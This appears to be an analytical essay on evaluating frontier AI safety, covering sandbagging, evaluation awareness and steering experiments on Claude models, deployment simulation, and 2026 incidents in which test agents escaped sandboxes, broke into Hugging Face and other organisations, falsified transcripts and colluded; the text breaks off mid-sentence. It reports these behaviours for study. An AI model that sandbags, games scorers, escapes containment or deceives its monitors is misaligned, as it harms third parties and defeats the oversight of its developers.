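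Barrett and colleagues declined to publish numbers for these probabilities because any values would be highly subjective. They found moderate confirmation that the model does not reliably show the behaviours that the awareness tests measure, and only weak confirmation that it lacks the awareness that would matter in use. They reached the same two verdicts for stealth. Two of the five stealth tests provided most of the confirmation, one in which the model has to cover up what it has done and one in which it has to get forbidden content past a monitor. Two others counted slightly against DeepMind's claim. In one, models swayed people's decisions without detection 35% to 56% of the time, though the reviewers thought that this measured persuasion more than stealth.

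### One doubt under both branches

DeepMind's argument looks sturdier than either half of its evidence, because the conclusion survives if one half is wrong. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the stealth tests have misled us and a 5% chance that the awareness tests have. If the two errors are independent, the chance that both have happened is

0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025

or 0.25%. If instead a single fault would spoil both sets of tests, and there is a 5% chance of that fault, then the chance that both are wrong is 5%, which is 20 times as high. The second branch adds nothing.

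Even a small shared doubt dominates. Let s be the probability of the shared fault, and let a and b be the probabilities of separate faults when the shared one is absent. The chance that both branches fail is

s + (1 − s)ab

With s at 1% and a and b at 4%, each branch still has about a 5% chance of being wrong, but the chance that both are wrong is now 1.16%, nearly five times what it would be if the doubts were independent. Of that 1.16%, 1 percentage point comes from s.

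Sandbagging, or failing a test on purpose, is one such shared fault. To sandbag undetected, a model must know that it is being tested and be able to conceal what it can do, so it must have some of both abilities that the tests are meant to detect. This makes sandbagging especially troublesome, because it is more likely to spoil both sets of results when both conclusions are false. Poor elicitation, where evaluators fail to find the prompts and tools that bring out the model's best performance, could also affect both branches, although it involves no deceit.

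Doubts about steps 1 to 4 add further uncertainty. If there is a 10% chance that severe harm needs neither exceptional stealth nor awareness, even perfect tests of both would not reduce that chance.

### When a pass counts

The philosopher of science Karl Popper thought that supporting evidence is easy to find if you look for it. In *Conjectures and Refutations* (1963), he argued that a result supports a theory only if it comes from a genuine attempt to refute it. His favourite example was Einstein's prediction that the sun's gravity would bend starlight by a certain amount. Astronomers tested this during the eclipse of 1919, and finding no bending would have been strong evidence against the theory.

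Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, has made the idea more exact, most fully in *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing* (2018). In her account, a claim passes a severe test if the results fit it and would probably have fit it less well if it were false. A long clean record can fail this standard, because a rare enough fault would probably not have shown up in it.

Severity depends on which error one has in mind, and so the same score can be a severe test of one claim and no test at all of another. The claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks basic awareness could be false in several ways. With invented figures, the tests might do as follows:

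| How the claim could be false | Chance that the tests would expose it |
|---|---|
| The model has basic awareness and uses it whenever that helps | 90% |
| The model has it but is clumsy with configuration files | 30% |
| The model has it and fails the tests on purpose | close to 0 |

A low score is good evidence against the first possibility and almost none against the third. A Bayesian might still be confident that the third is very improbable, perhaps because earlier models showed no sign of it. Mayo would answer that this confidence did not come from the test, and that nobody should report it as a test result. This is a good rule for safety cases because it requires the author to state the other reason for confidence, so that critics can examine it.

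Balesni and colleagues discuss three ways to deal with sandbagging, each of which could make the tests more severe. The first is to show that the model is incapable of it. This cannot work for stealth and awareness, because the argument would have to assume that the model lacks the abilities the tests are supposed to measure.

Evaluators can also read the reasoning that a model writes before it acts. Google DeepMind found 99.98% of Gemini 3 Pro's written reasoning comprehensible and 99.85% of it informative about the output. This is encouraging only if a model that meant to fail a test would reason about it in writing. Balesni and colleagues thought that nobody could make this argument with 2024 methods if a model could do such reasoning entirely in its activations.

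The remaining approach is to prevent sandbagging, for instance by training the model on examples of excellent performance in similar tasks and then testing it on new tasks. This should make it hard for a sandbagging model to keep holding back. But in tasks with many steps, the model's own earlier actions soon lead to situations that the training examples don't cover. The examples also have to come from a source at least as capable as the model really is.

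Comparing successive models may also help. Balesni and colleagues suggest investigating when a stronger model suddenly does worse on a test of dangerous abilities. Gemini 3 Pro did much worse than the Gemini 2.5 models on one stealth test, "Oversight Pattern". The drop doesn't prove anything, because the comparison is reliable only for models that differ mainly in size or computing power, but a severe tester would want to explain it before counting it in the model's favour.

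Popper held that surviving severe tests shows how a theory has performed so far but does not make it more probable. Wesley Salmon and other critics asked why, in that case, anyone should rely on a well-tested theory when deciding what to do next. A company deciding whether to release a model faces the same question. It needs some link between the tests and later use, just as Carnap needed a law to draw a conclusion about his burnt match.

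Assurance 2.0 requires more than severe tests. Confidence must be "indefeasible", which means that no credible doubt remains that could change the conclusion, a more modest goal than Peirce's indefeasible truth. Severity measures how well a test deals with one particular doubt, while indefeasibility requires that somebody has looked for all the credible doubts and dealt with each one. Where a doubt remains, the developer has to assess the risk and explain why it is acceptable. Barrett and colleagues considered DeepMind's case incomplete by that standard because it left doubts open without assessing the risk or explaining why it was acceptable.

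Assurance 2.0 has its own difficulties. People must judge which doubts are credible, and a team will not notice that it has overlooked one. The reviewers also cited aviation's one-in-a-billion failure rate, which black-box tests cannot demonstrate. No current language model could meet that standard, so it is little help in choosing between two models. The reviewers conceded that the gaps in DeepMind's case reflect the state of the field, and they found the case unusually explicit about its structure and weak points.

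### Inability arguments in 2026

DeepMind has kept the inability argument in its general rules. Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published ten days before the review, a model that reaches none of the listed capability levels poses an acceptable risk "because it should not possess the capabilities required". The framework calls for a safety case only when a model reaches one of the "critical" levels. Test results that show inability can therefore remove the need for a safety case as well as support one.

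The new framework also moves stealth and situational awareness to a lower tier. In November 2025, these abilities defined a critical level, though an exploratory one. Almost the same definition now applies to a "tracked" level, which covers harms that are significant but not severe. A model that reaches this level must undergo periodic assessments of the remaining risk, which can take account of its propensities and the company's defences. This requirement is firmer than the exploratory level, which had no acceptance criteria, but reaching the tracked level does not by itself trigger a safety case.

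Other developers base their safety arguments on more than one kind of claim. In a pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its models, Anthropic (2025) argued that the models had weak deception capabilities on complex tasks and lacked consistent dangerous goals. The company admitted that it did not have high confidence in its elicitation of those capabilities. It also considered, separately for each claim, whether deception by the model could have distorted the evidence. This was the right check to make, because the same problem might undermine both claims. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the pilot report in October 2025 and Anthropic's later report on Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026. Barrett and colleagues regard these reviews as the closest precedent for their own, which they conducted with only limited help from the developer.

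*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (August 2026) reworks DeepMind's case so that it rests mainly on control, meaning safeguards that should hold even if the model tries to get round them. It concludes that many of the known defeaters would defeat an inability argument that stood alone, and that there is a strong case for removing the inability argument altogether. For example, a model may use strategies with no human counterpart, in which case a comparison with the stealthiest humans would be weak evidence of how dangerous the model is.

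Control has an advantage for untested conditions because evaluators assume that the model would attempt harm, so they don't have to predict whether it would. They can also test the safeguards severely by paying a red team, a group that plays the attacker, to defeat them. But as Balesni and colleagues explain, such a test is convincing only if the red team is better at defeating the safeguards than the model would be. To show that, the developer has to know how capable the model is, which still requires ruling out sandbagging.

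## Claude models that recognise tests: when the test changes the behaviour

A model that recognises a test can fail it on purpose, which was one of the doubts about DeepMind's safety case. It can also behave better than it would elsewhere, which makes its good results weak evidence about real use. Anthropic saw signs of this in 2025 while testing Claude Sonnet 4.5, and tried to measure its effect by altering the model's activations.

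A system card is a developer's report on a new model and its test results. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* describes an automated auditor, a second model that invents scenarios and plays the other characters in them. In about 13% of the auditor's transcripts, Sonnet 4.5 refused or objected because it suspected a test or a trick. In one, a simulated user kept stating a strong political opinion and then reversing it. Sonnet 4.5 replied that people don't change their minds this way and that it thought the user was testing it.

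*Evaluation awareness* is the usual name for a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) credits the term to Needham and colleagues (2025). To measure it, researchers can count how often a model mentions a test unprompted, ask it to sort transcripts into tests and real use, or look for signs of suspicion in its activations.

How often a model mentions being tested can be a poor guide to how well it recognises tests. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, found that an early version of Sonnet 4.5 commented on being in an evaluation 16.6% of the time, compared with 3.5% for the older Sonnet 4 and 1.6% for Opus 4.1. But when UK AISI asked the models to tell tests from real use, Sonnet 4.5 did no better than the older models, which could apparently recognise tests about as well but seldom mentioned it. Apollo Research,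 a non-profit evaluator, found that Sonnet 4.5 clearly referred to testing in 58% of cases, compared with 22% for Opus 4.1. Apollo could not rule out that this awareness partly explained Sonnet 4.5's low rate of deception.

### Suppressing the suspicion

To see whether suspicion of being tested affected Sonnet 4.5's behaviour, Anthropic's researchers looked for patterns in its activations that seemed to represent that suspicion. They found ten with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into separate features, which people or other models then label. One was labelled "fake or suspicious content". They made four more by subtraction. For example, they subtracted the model's activations on "The following is a real scenario" from its activations on "The following is a fictional scenario".

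Each pattern is a list of numbers, or vector. If a is the model's activations at some token, v is the vector and c sets the strength, the researchers replaced a with

a′ = a − cv

They did this at every token, for one vector at a time. Researchers call this kind of intervention steering.

The main experiment used 100 honeypots, scenarios that offer a tempting chance to misbehave. In one, the model works for a company and has been passing the company's techniques to students. A compliance scan is about to reveal this, but a maintenance window would let the model delete the files without leaving a log. Without steering, Sonnet 4.5 voiced suspicion in more than 80% of the honeypots and misbehaved in none.

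Steering against any of the 14 vectors made the model mention tests less often. For some vectors it also made the model misbehave, mostly in 1% to 5% of the honeypots and in 8% or 9% at most. The model never misbehaved when steered against ten randomly chosen features. In the scenario with the maintenance window, steering against one vector led the model to finish its routine tasks and then delete the files. Without steering, it had refused to delete them and had not mentioned a test, so suspicion may affect a model's behaviour even when the model doesn't express it.

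The effect of steering varied between sets of scenarios. In 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, the model always voiced suspicion and never misbehaved. Steering raised misbehaviour to one or a few cases in 50. In a set about financial crime, the model voiced suspicion only 10% of the time, and steering produced no misbehaviour.

The clean record on the honeypots therefore seems to depend at least partly on something in these vectors. The 8% or 9% figure is not typical, because it is the highest of 14 results and the researchers chose steering strengths that made the effects easy to see. The researchers also couldn't rule out that a vector mixed suspicion with something else, such as ethical behaviour, or that steering had damaged the model's reasoning. The random features make general damage less likely, but they don't rule out a mixed vector.

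The results also don't show that Sonnet 4.5 was trying to deceive anyone. As Anthropic points out, noticing a test might simply remind the model of its ethical principles. Even with steering, it misbehaved less in the honeypots than unsteered Sonnet 4, which misbehaved about 11% of the time.

Other developers' models show similar effects. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026), a post by researchers at Apollo and OpenAI, states that awareness of testing has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports steering an open model, Llama 3.3 Nemotron 49B, to be less or more aware of being tested. Suppressing awareness hardly changed the model's self-preservation score, but inducing it lowered the score from 56.7% to 39.9%. Without steering, only 0.8% of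 the model's answers contained words about testing, so there may have been little awareness to suppress.

### The belief and the situation

Steering changes whether the model treats a situation as a test. It doesn't change whether the situation is one. ("Belief" is a convenient word for what steering changes, whether or not a model has beliefs in the full sense.) For the honeypots, there are four combinations:

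| | Model suspects a test | Model does not suspect a test |
|---|---|---|
| **The situation is a test** | misbehaves in 0 of 100 | misbehaves in up to 8 or 9 of 100, under steering |
| **The situation is real** | not observed | not observed |

The top-left cell is approximate, since Sonnet 4.5 did not voice suspicion in every honeypot. A safety claim about use concerns the bottom row, but the experiment supports a would-conditional about the top row: "If Sonnet 4.5 received these emails while researchers suppressed this vector, it would delete the files." The researchers created that condition, and no customer will ever put the model in it.

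To apply the result to real use, we need the premise that a real situation differs from a test only in what it leads the model to believe. This premise plays the same role as Carnap's law about substances, but it is much less secure. A real company has years of untidy email and staff who answer questions, so the model would receive different text. A model with good evidence that a situation was real might also represent something the steered model did not, such as that real people could get hurt, and that might make it more careful. But a real situation might offer better opportunities for harm than the researchers thought of.

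The sentence "if the model did not suspect a test, it would delete the files" is ambiguous, because its "if" clause can be made true in two ways. Researchers can keep the scenario and change the model's activations, or they can replace the scenario with one that gives no cause for suspicion. Steering tests what the model does in the first case, but a company deciding whether to release the model needs to know what it would do in the second.

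A model that suspects it is being tested can also look worse than it is. Anthropic raises the possibility that earlier models recognised the fiction in some tests and "played along". If so, some of Sonnet 4's misbehaviour was role-play, and its 11% rate is a doubtful baseline for judging the steered Sonnet 4.5.

The experiment is more useful for explaining Sonnet 4.5's clean record than for predicting its behaviour in use. If the steering vector represents suspicion and little else, the rise from 0 to 8 or 9 in 100 is good evidence against the claim that the model would have refused in every honeypot whether or not it suspected a test. If steering had changed nothing, that claim would have passed a fairly severe test.

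### Later models

In 2026 Anthropic repeated the experiment on newer models. Its result for Opus 4.6, quoted in *Claude Opus 4.6* by the blogger thezvi, was that suppressing the model's awareness of being tested modestly increased some misbehaviour, especially cooperation with misuse and with harmful instructions, and had limited effects otherwise. Anthropic offered two explanations. Opus 4.6 may be more willing to help with misuse in real use than in tests. Or asking whether something is a test may be part of how the model spots misuse, in which case it would also grow suspicious of real criminals and refuse them. The second explanation concerns the bottom left of the table, where a model mistakes a real situation for a test, and steering cannot show what happens there.

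According to hugobowne's summary in *Evaluation Awareness*, suppressing Claude Mythos Preview's awareness of being tested again made it cooperate more with misuse but had little effect on deception or power-seeking. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 voiced suspicion that it was being tested significantly more often than earlier models, and that its internal representations could largely distinguish tests from real use. The effects on its behaviour had so far been modest.

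Some tests are no longer useful because models recognise them. Anthropic decided not to publish full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on scenarios about blackmail, murder and framing someone for a crime, according to a passage quoted by Simon Willison, a software developer. The model had recognised so many of the scenarios that Anthropic did not trust the results to represent its behaviour in a real emergency. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* mentions an outside evaluator that declined to give any verdict on a frontier model's alignment for the same reason.

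UK AISI encountered this problem in *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, which tested four Claude models acting as research agents inside an AI company. The 297 scenarios varied the purpose of the research, the method and whether the work threatened the model's own future. None of the models attempted sabotage unprompted. Even if we treat the scenarios as independent trials, the rule of three shows only that the rate of sabotage is below about 1% in scenarios like these.

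In another, less direct test, UK AISI had a different model start a sabotage attempt, cut it off partway, and gave the transcript to the tested model as its own history. Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage in 7% of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4%, Opus 4.6 in 3% and Opus 4.7 in none. When the history included reasoning about sabotage and Mythos Preview continued the sabotage, its private reasoning did not match what it told users 65% of the time. The figure was 5% to 8% for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Models may rarely be given such a history in real use, though one could inherit it from another model on the same project.

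All four models could reliably tell UK AISI's scenarios from real use when asked. UK AISI advised caution because the models might have behaved differently when they recognised a test, and because 297 scenarios cover few of the ways a model could misbehave. Writing 10,000 more scenarios of the same kind would cover more of these, but if the models recognised all of them as tests, the results still might not show how the models behave in real use.

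Anthropic's newest measurements, from November 2026, cover Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator examines each audit transcript using interpretability tools, which read the model's activations, and a judge then scores the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the readings connect awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model made. cheema's LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026) reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

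cheema complains that the system card barely estimates how awareness changed the model's behaviour, in either direction or size. This is a reasonable complaint, since a score of 6 already implies some effect on a choice. If awareness made the model more honest in 43% of transcripts, a reader should trust the audit much less than if it only made the model add a remark.

Anthropic put its models in a sandbox (an isolated environment) that it had deliberately weakened, and gave them more than 1,800 tasks, most of which they could solve only by escaping. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of the tasks, down from 21% for Mythos 5.1. The model may have become safer, more suspicious that it was being tested, or both. Opus 5.5 did about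 as well, at 3.3%, although its awareness score was almost the same as Mythos 5.1's. This is a small reason to think that suspicion doesn't explain the whole improvement, but the awareness scores come from different transcripts.

Anthropic concedes that the greater suspicion makes behaviour in real use harder to predict. It also relies on monitoring during training, internal transcripts and outside testers. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

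### Reading a cause and testing for one

A score of 6 implies that the model would have chosen differently without the suspicion, but the investigator only reads activations and doesn't change them. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) checked how well tools of this kind support such causal claims. Most of the team work at Anthropic.

CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits) is a system that runs a model on tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, and picks out unexpected behaviour. An AI investigator then edits the prompt and counts how often the behaviour recurs. For example, a user asked the open model Gemma-3-27B about some code with a function called randomNum, which took inputs named "max" and "min". Gemma misstated the function's range in 26 of 30 answers. When the investigator renamed the inputs "a" and "b", Gemma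 made the mistake in only 1 of 30, which showed that the original names had caused the error.

Each edit shows whether a claim such as "if the inputs had other names, the description would change" is true. Karvonen and colleagues counted a claim as true if the edit changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if the change was no more than 15 points. They then showed Claude Opus 4.8 the original transcript and one claim, and asked how likely the claim was to be true. In some runs Opus could also use one of three tools that read the tested model's activations: a sparse autoencoder, a tool that describes activations in ordinary language, or a model trained to answer questions about them.

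None of the three tools helped Opus predict better than it did from the transcript alone, and the same was true with GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as predictors. The tools usually picked up both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never the connection between them. The tool that writes descriptions produced an explicit statement that the part of the prompt caused the behaviour for only 0.6% of the true claims.

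The same tools had worked in earlier studies, where researchers fine-tuned a model to have a secret. In those cases, the secret shows up in the activations as something unrelated to the conversation. In ordinary behaviour, by contrast, the cause is already in the prompt, where anyone can read it.

Training worked better. Karvonen and colleagues trained two models on CHIVE's results to predict whether an edit would change their own behaviour. Both improved substantially, even on kinds of prompt that were not in their training, and did about as well as Opus 4.8, which read the same transcripts without any special training. But a model trained on another model's results predicted that model's behaviour just as well as that model predicted its own. The training seems to have taught general facts about how the model behaves, and there was no sign that a model can examine its own internal processes.

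This result weakens scores like the 43%. It doesn't count against the steering experiments, because Karvonen's team allowed their tools only to read activations. A tool that could change the prompt or the activations would have been running the experiment instead of predicting its result. Karvonen and colleagues conclude that causal claims based on activation readings are only suggestive until someone checks them with an intervention. They add that CHIVE's behaviours are simpler than those in system cards, and that unspoken awareness of a test is a harder case, because nobody has a clean edit that removes only the awareness. Deleting every suspicious detail from a honeypot also changes the scenario.

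### Why tests have to be safe

Anthropic and UK AISI both want more realistic tests. Some safety researchers argue that realism has a limit, because evaluators have to test a model where it can't do serious harm before anyone trusts it where it can. The tests will then always differ in at least one way from the conditions that matter most, a difference these researchers call the safe-to-dangerous shift. A capable model intent on causing harm could look for signs that serious harm was now possible, and behave well until it found them.

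Such a model could pass tests without being good at recognising them, by misbehaving only when it saw something that evaluators could not have produced. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives the example of the factors of RSA-2048, a number so large that no one is known to have factored it. A model that misbehaved only when it saw those factors would pass every test that anyone can currently run, even if it mistook almost all real use for testing. Unlike with a planted trigger, no one would have to install this behaviour. More ordinary signs might also work, such as a long series of news reports about the model's release.

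It is also hard to find out whether a model can tell a test from deployment. Any pretend deployment that evaluators build is itself a test, so a model that behaves the same way there as in a pretend test may have correctly recognised both as tests.

Carlsmith calls the broader problem "generalization without room for mistakes". Developers train and test a model on safe inputs and need it to behave well on dangerous ones, where a bad enough failure leaves nobody able to try again. He lists five things that make this harder: evaluators may misjudge behaviour even on safe inputs, developers may be unable to produce the behaviour they want, some safe inputs are unavailable, the model may work against its evaluators, and nobody understands its internals well. As models become more capable, fewer tests are safe. For example, a model that is very good at hacking may not be safe to run behind ordinary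 computer security.

He also gives reasons not to despair. He is confident that his friend Bob would not kill him given the chance, even though Bob has never had one. Engineers landed people on the moon on their first attempt. And a model only needs to behave well on the dangerous inputs it will actually receive.

These comparisons show that people can sometimes know what would happen in untested conditions, but in each case they relied on other evidence. Confidence in Bob draws on long acquaintance and on what people are generally like. The moon landing relied on well-tested physics, and a rocket, unlike an AI model, could not deceive its engineers. Carlsmith also makes a more practical suggestion, which is to divide the problem in two. If developers could first make sure that a model was not hiding its intentions, predicting its behaviour on dangerous inputs would be an ordinary scientific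 question, and they could safely study similar changes in conditions. For instance, they could check whether a model that behaves well with a little access in a simulation still does so with a great deal. Carlsmith thinks the methods for ruling out hidden intentions could easily fail.

Whether a model's actions are dangerous depends on what its tools are connected to, but the model receives only text and other data. If a test supplies the same data as real use would, the model cannot tell the two apart. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Sonnet 4.5*, argues that some of Anthropic's tests were already like this, because the model could easily have met the same situation in real use, and that Sonnet 4.5 had improved on those tests too.

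### Tests built from real conversations

OpenAI has tried to build tests of this kind on a large scale. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues start from conversations that users had with an earlier model, with identifying details removed. They cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages and have the unreleased model write the next reply. A grading model counts how often the replies show each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about tools. After the release, the researchers compare these rates with the rates in real use. They studied about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026.

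Across 60 comparisons, the correlation between predicted and observed rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. It is probably this high partly because some kinds of misbehaviour are always much more common than others. A harder test is to compare the forecasts with the assumption that each rate will stay the same as for the previous model. For GPT-5.4, the forecasts were closer in 11 of the 20 categories, and Williams and colleagues found no evidence that they were better overall. The forecasts did better where rates had changed. Among categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation got the direction right in 12 of the 13 cases that both it and OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts covered. The difficult prompts got the direction right in 7.

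The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser to do a sum while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and the observed rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. A mismatch between the simulation and the real service seems to have caused the error, not a change in what users asked. If the simulation had matched the service perfectly, the largest error for any category would have been a factor of about 2.5.

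The simulation was much harder to recognise than an ordinary test. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts, it classified 5.38% of real conversations and 5.12% of simulated ones as evaluations. It did the same for between 98.9% and 100% of the transcripts in each of six groups of traditional tests. So if a model misbehaved whenever it detected no sign of a test, it would misbehave about as often in the simulation as in real use, as long as both gave it the opportunity.

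The safe-to-dangerous argument still applies to that last condition. Old conversations contain only the opportunities that old models had, so they cannot show what a new model would do with a tool that none of its predecessors could use. Like any finite test, a simulation can also miss very rare failures.

Agents are harder to simulate than chat because they act on files and networks. Researchers can't let an unreleased model act on live systems, since it might cause the harm they are trying to forecast. Williams and colleagues instead had a second model invent the results of the agent's actions, for about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. When this simulator could consult the original session, a copy of the code, and records of past results, a judging model shown one real and one simulated session mistook the simulated one for the real one 49.5% of the time. When the simulator lacked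 that help, the judge made this mistake 11.6% of the time.

This is close to the 50% expected from guessing, but the judge was GPT-5.4, and the researchers had tuned the simulator against it. A more capable model might notice more, and it could also run its own checks, for example by sending an outside server a new question whose answer the simulator could not know.

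## The Hugging Face breach of July 2026: what a refutation refutes

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Evaluators usually have to argue about what a model would do outside its test environment, but these agents got out, and investigators could read what they had done.

### What happened

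The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must break into a piece of software through one specified flaw. OpenAI explains in a technical report published in August that it ran the agents without the filters that block dangerous requests in its products, to measure the most its models could do. Most of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained to be very persistent and did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is available to the public with more safeguards.

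The agents had no direct internet connection and no approved way to contact one another, but they reached the internet and communicated through a shared internal service that supplied software packages. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The three investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI.

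The breach seems to have started with impossible tasks. No model has ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. These make up 22% of the set but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the right answer to any task. They wrongly believed that an automated scorer would also check how they had got the answer, and they began looking for ways to fool the scorer.

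OpenAI describes the attack as a search for solutions. METR thinks that most agents wanted to learn how the scorer worked. When METR had an AI model classify 100 agents' reasons, 97 showed interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or other agents' records, so the two accounts overlap. Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Such concerns rarely stopped agents, though at least one refused to take part.

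### What people had assumed

Neither report cites an earlier public promise that the agents would stay inside. The documents do show a design, and several decisions that made sense only if the design worked. On 26 May, agents in training runs reached the internet through the shared service, and an internal team noticed some of this around then. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run, and they advised that it did not need to stop. On 5 July, OpenAI discovered that agents had taken administrator control of the service. It rebuilt the service, tightened access and resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July.

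Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed these signs or failed to act on them. Others continued to accept that the environment was sealed after someone had already rejected that belief.

Three claims are worth separating here:

- The environment was sealed, so no agent could get out.
- The agents would not leave even if they could.
- Earlier tests were representative of how the agents would behave in July.

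### One failure, several premises

The French physicist Pierre Duhem argued in *The Aim and Structure of Physical Theory* (1906) that an experiment cannot refute a single hypothesis, because it takes a group of hypotheses to make a prediction. Suppose that a hypothesis H and some further assumptions together imply an observation O:

(H ∧ A₁ ∧ … ∧ Aₙ) ⊃ O

If O fails to appear, we can conclude only that at least one of the premises is false. Duhem's example was Foucault's finding that light travels more slowly in water than in air. Newton's theory that light consists of particles implied the opposite, but only when combined with assumptions about how water acts on the particles. A defender of the particle theory could give up one of those assumptions instead.

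Safety engineering often has a different structure. The prediction that no agent would break into an outside company does not need the first two claims together, since either is enough:

sealed ⊃ no breach

would not leave ⊃ no breach

The breach therefore refutes both. Engineers add layers of protection so that one can fail without causing harm. When the harm occurs anyway, every layer has failed.

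The two claims can also fail separately, as they did in May. On 8 May, an agent in a training run tried to reach the internet and could not. The attempt was evidence against the claim that agents would not leave. The seal held that day but failed on 26 May.

Duhem's problem also applies within each claim, because refuting a claim doesn't show which of its assumptions was false. "Sealed" assumes that the containers had no direct connection, that the shared service had no flaw an agent could exploit, and that the network controls covered every indirect route. The first assumption was true. Similarly, the breach shows that some agents would leave in some conditions, but not which feature of those conditions mattered. OpenAI blames a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents.

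Duhem's point properly applies to the claim about earlier tests, because that claim predicts good behaviour only if the earlier tests were also clean, and they were not. When OpenAI reviewed old records after the breach, it found that cheating and out-of-bounds probing had increased during training runs that contributed to the research model, and that serious unauthorised communication between agents had risen sharply. The model had been rewarded for some of this behaviour. The earlier record may therefore have been fairly representative, but nobody had read it closely enough to notice the behaviour.

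### What each investigation gave up

OpenAI stopped assuming that cutting the direct connection was enough, and concluded that no single control should count as fully reliable. It still claimed that the safeguards in its products would have caught the attack. In preliminary experiments, the research models' tendency to compromise systems outside the task could fall by a factor of more than 100 when they ran with the product's instructions and software. OpenAI also ran its automatic reviewer on records of the attack and found that the reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record.

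Both results support the claim, but neither settles it. A reduction by a factor of 100 would still leave 7 of the 700 attackers, and a single agent found the opening that hundreds of others then used. The real reduction might have been larger, because the agents recruited one another. Running a reviewer on old records shows which of those actions it would have stopped, but not what the agents would have tried next, and these agents had worked hard to fool an automated judge that did not exist.

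METR thought the product's filters would probably have blocked many of the actions, but assessing this was outside the scope of its investigation. The scope also excluded how the behaviour arose in training and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators to answer both of these questions after any such incident, and to establish whether the developer's planned fixes would address the root cause.

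METR's findings also undermine a premise that every test record relies on, that the transcript shows what the agent did. Agents had falsified entries in at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts. All the cases METR found were small and obvious trials, but a skilful falsification would have been harder to find. METR also had too much material to read, so it delegated much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part. METR noticed no lies but was not confident that it would have detected them. Duhem would have recognised the difficulty, since an observation in physics also depends on trusting the instruments.

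### Anthropic's three incidents

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports that Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. This happened in 6 of 141,006 runs, the earliest in April. The two organisations Anthropic had managed to contact had not noticed the access.

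The instructions for these models described a simulation without internet access, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside testing company. The models therefore reached the internet without breaking out of anything. While looking for their fictional targets, they attacked real ones.

Anthropic therefore dropped the assumption that the environment was configured as intended. It mostly kept its confidence in the models, and calls the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". It adds that the distinction is not sharp, and the models' behaviour supports this. Claude Opus 4.7 eventually recognised in all four of its runs that the target was real, but carried on. Claude Mythos 5 suspected that it was on the real internet and thought its plan would be wrong if so, but then persuaded itself that everything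 was simulated. An internal research model concluded that its target was real and stopped.

The claim "Claude would not attack a real company" is false for all three models. The narrower claim "Claude would not continue an attack on a company it had recognised as real" is false for Opus 4.7 but held in one trial with the internal model. The operational explanation is convincing for the internal model but much less so for Opus 4.7. Anthropic warns against concluding from three uncontrolled incidents that newer models behave better.

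The incidents also show how models behave in real situations that they take for tests, which Anthropic's steering experiments on Sonnet 4.5 could not show. In the honeypots, models behaved better when they suspected a test. In these incidents, the same suspicion made them behave worse, because an attack is permissible in an exercise. Whether a model behaves better or worse when it suspects a test evidently depends on what it thinks the test allows.

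### "Never" and "how often"

UK AISI had its own incident between 25 and 28 July. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, evaluators had deliberately given the agents open internet access and disabled some safety filters, so this incident did not involve a containment failure. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, notes that nobody had told the agents what they were forbidden to do online. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* reports that agents tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and invented online identities to press its maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and UK AISI found no evidence of harm.

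Cyber Daily quotes the institute's count: 19 unsanctioned actions, in 10 of 122 runs. One such run is enough to refute the claim that agents never do this, and the other nine add nothing to that refutation. They do matter to someone estimating a rate. The observed rate is 10/122, or 8.2%. A standard 95% interval contains every rate p that satisfies

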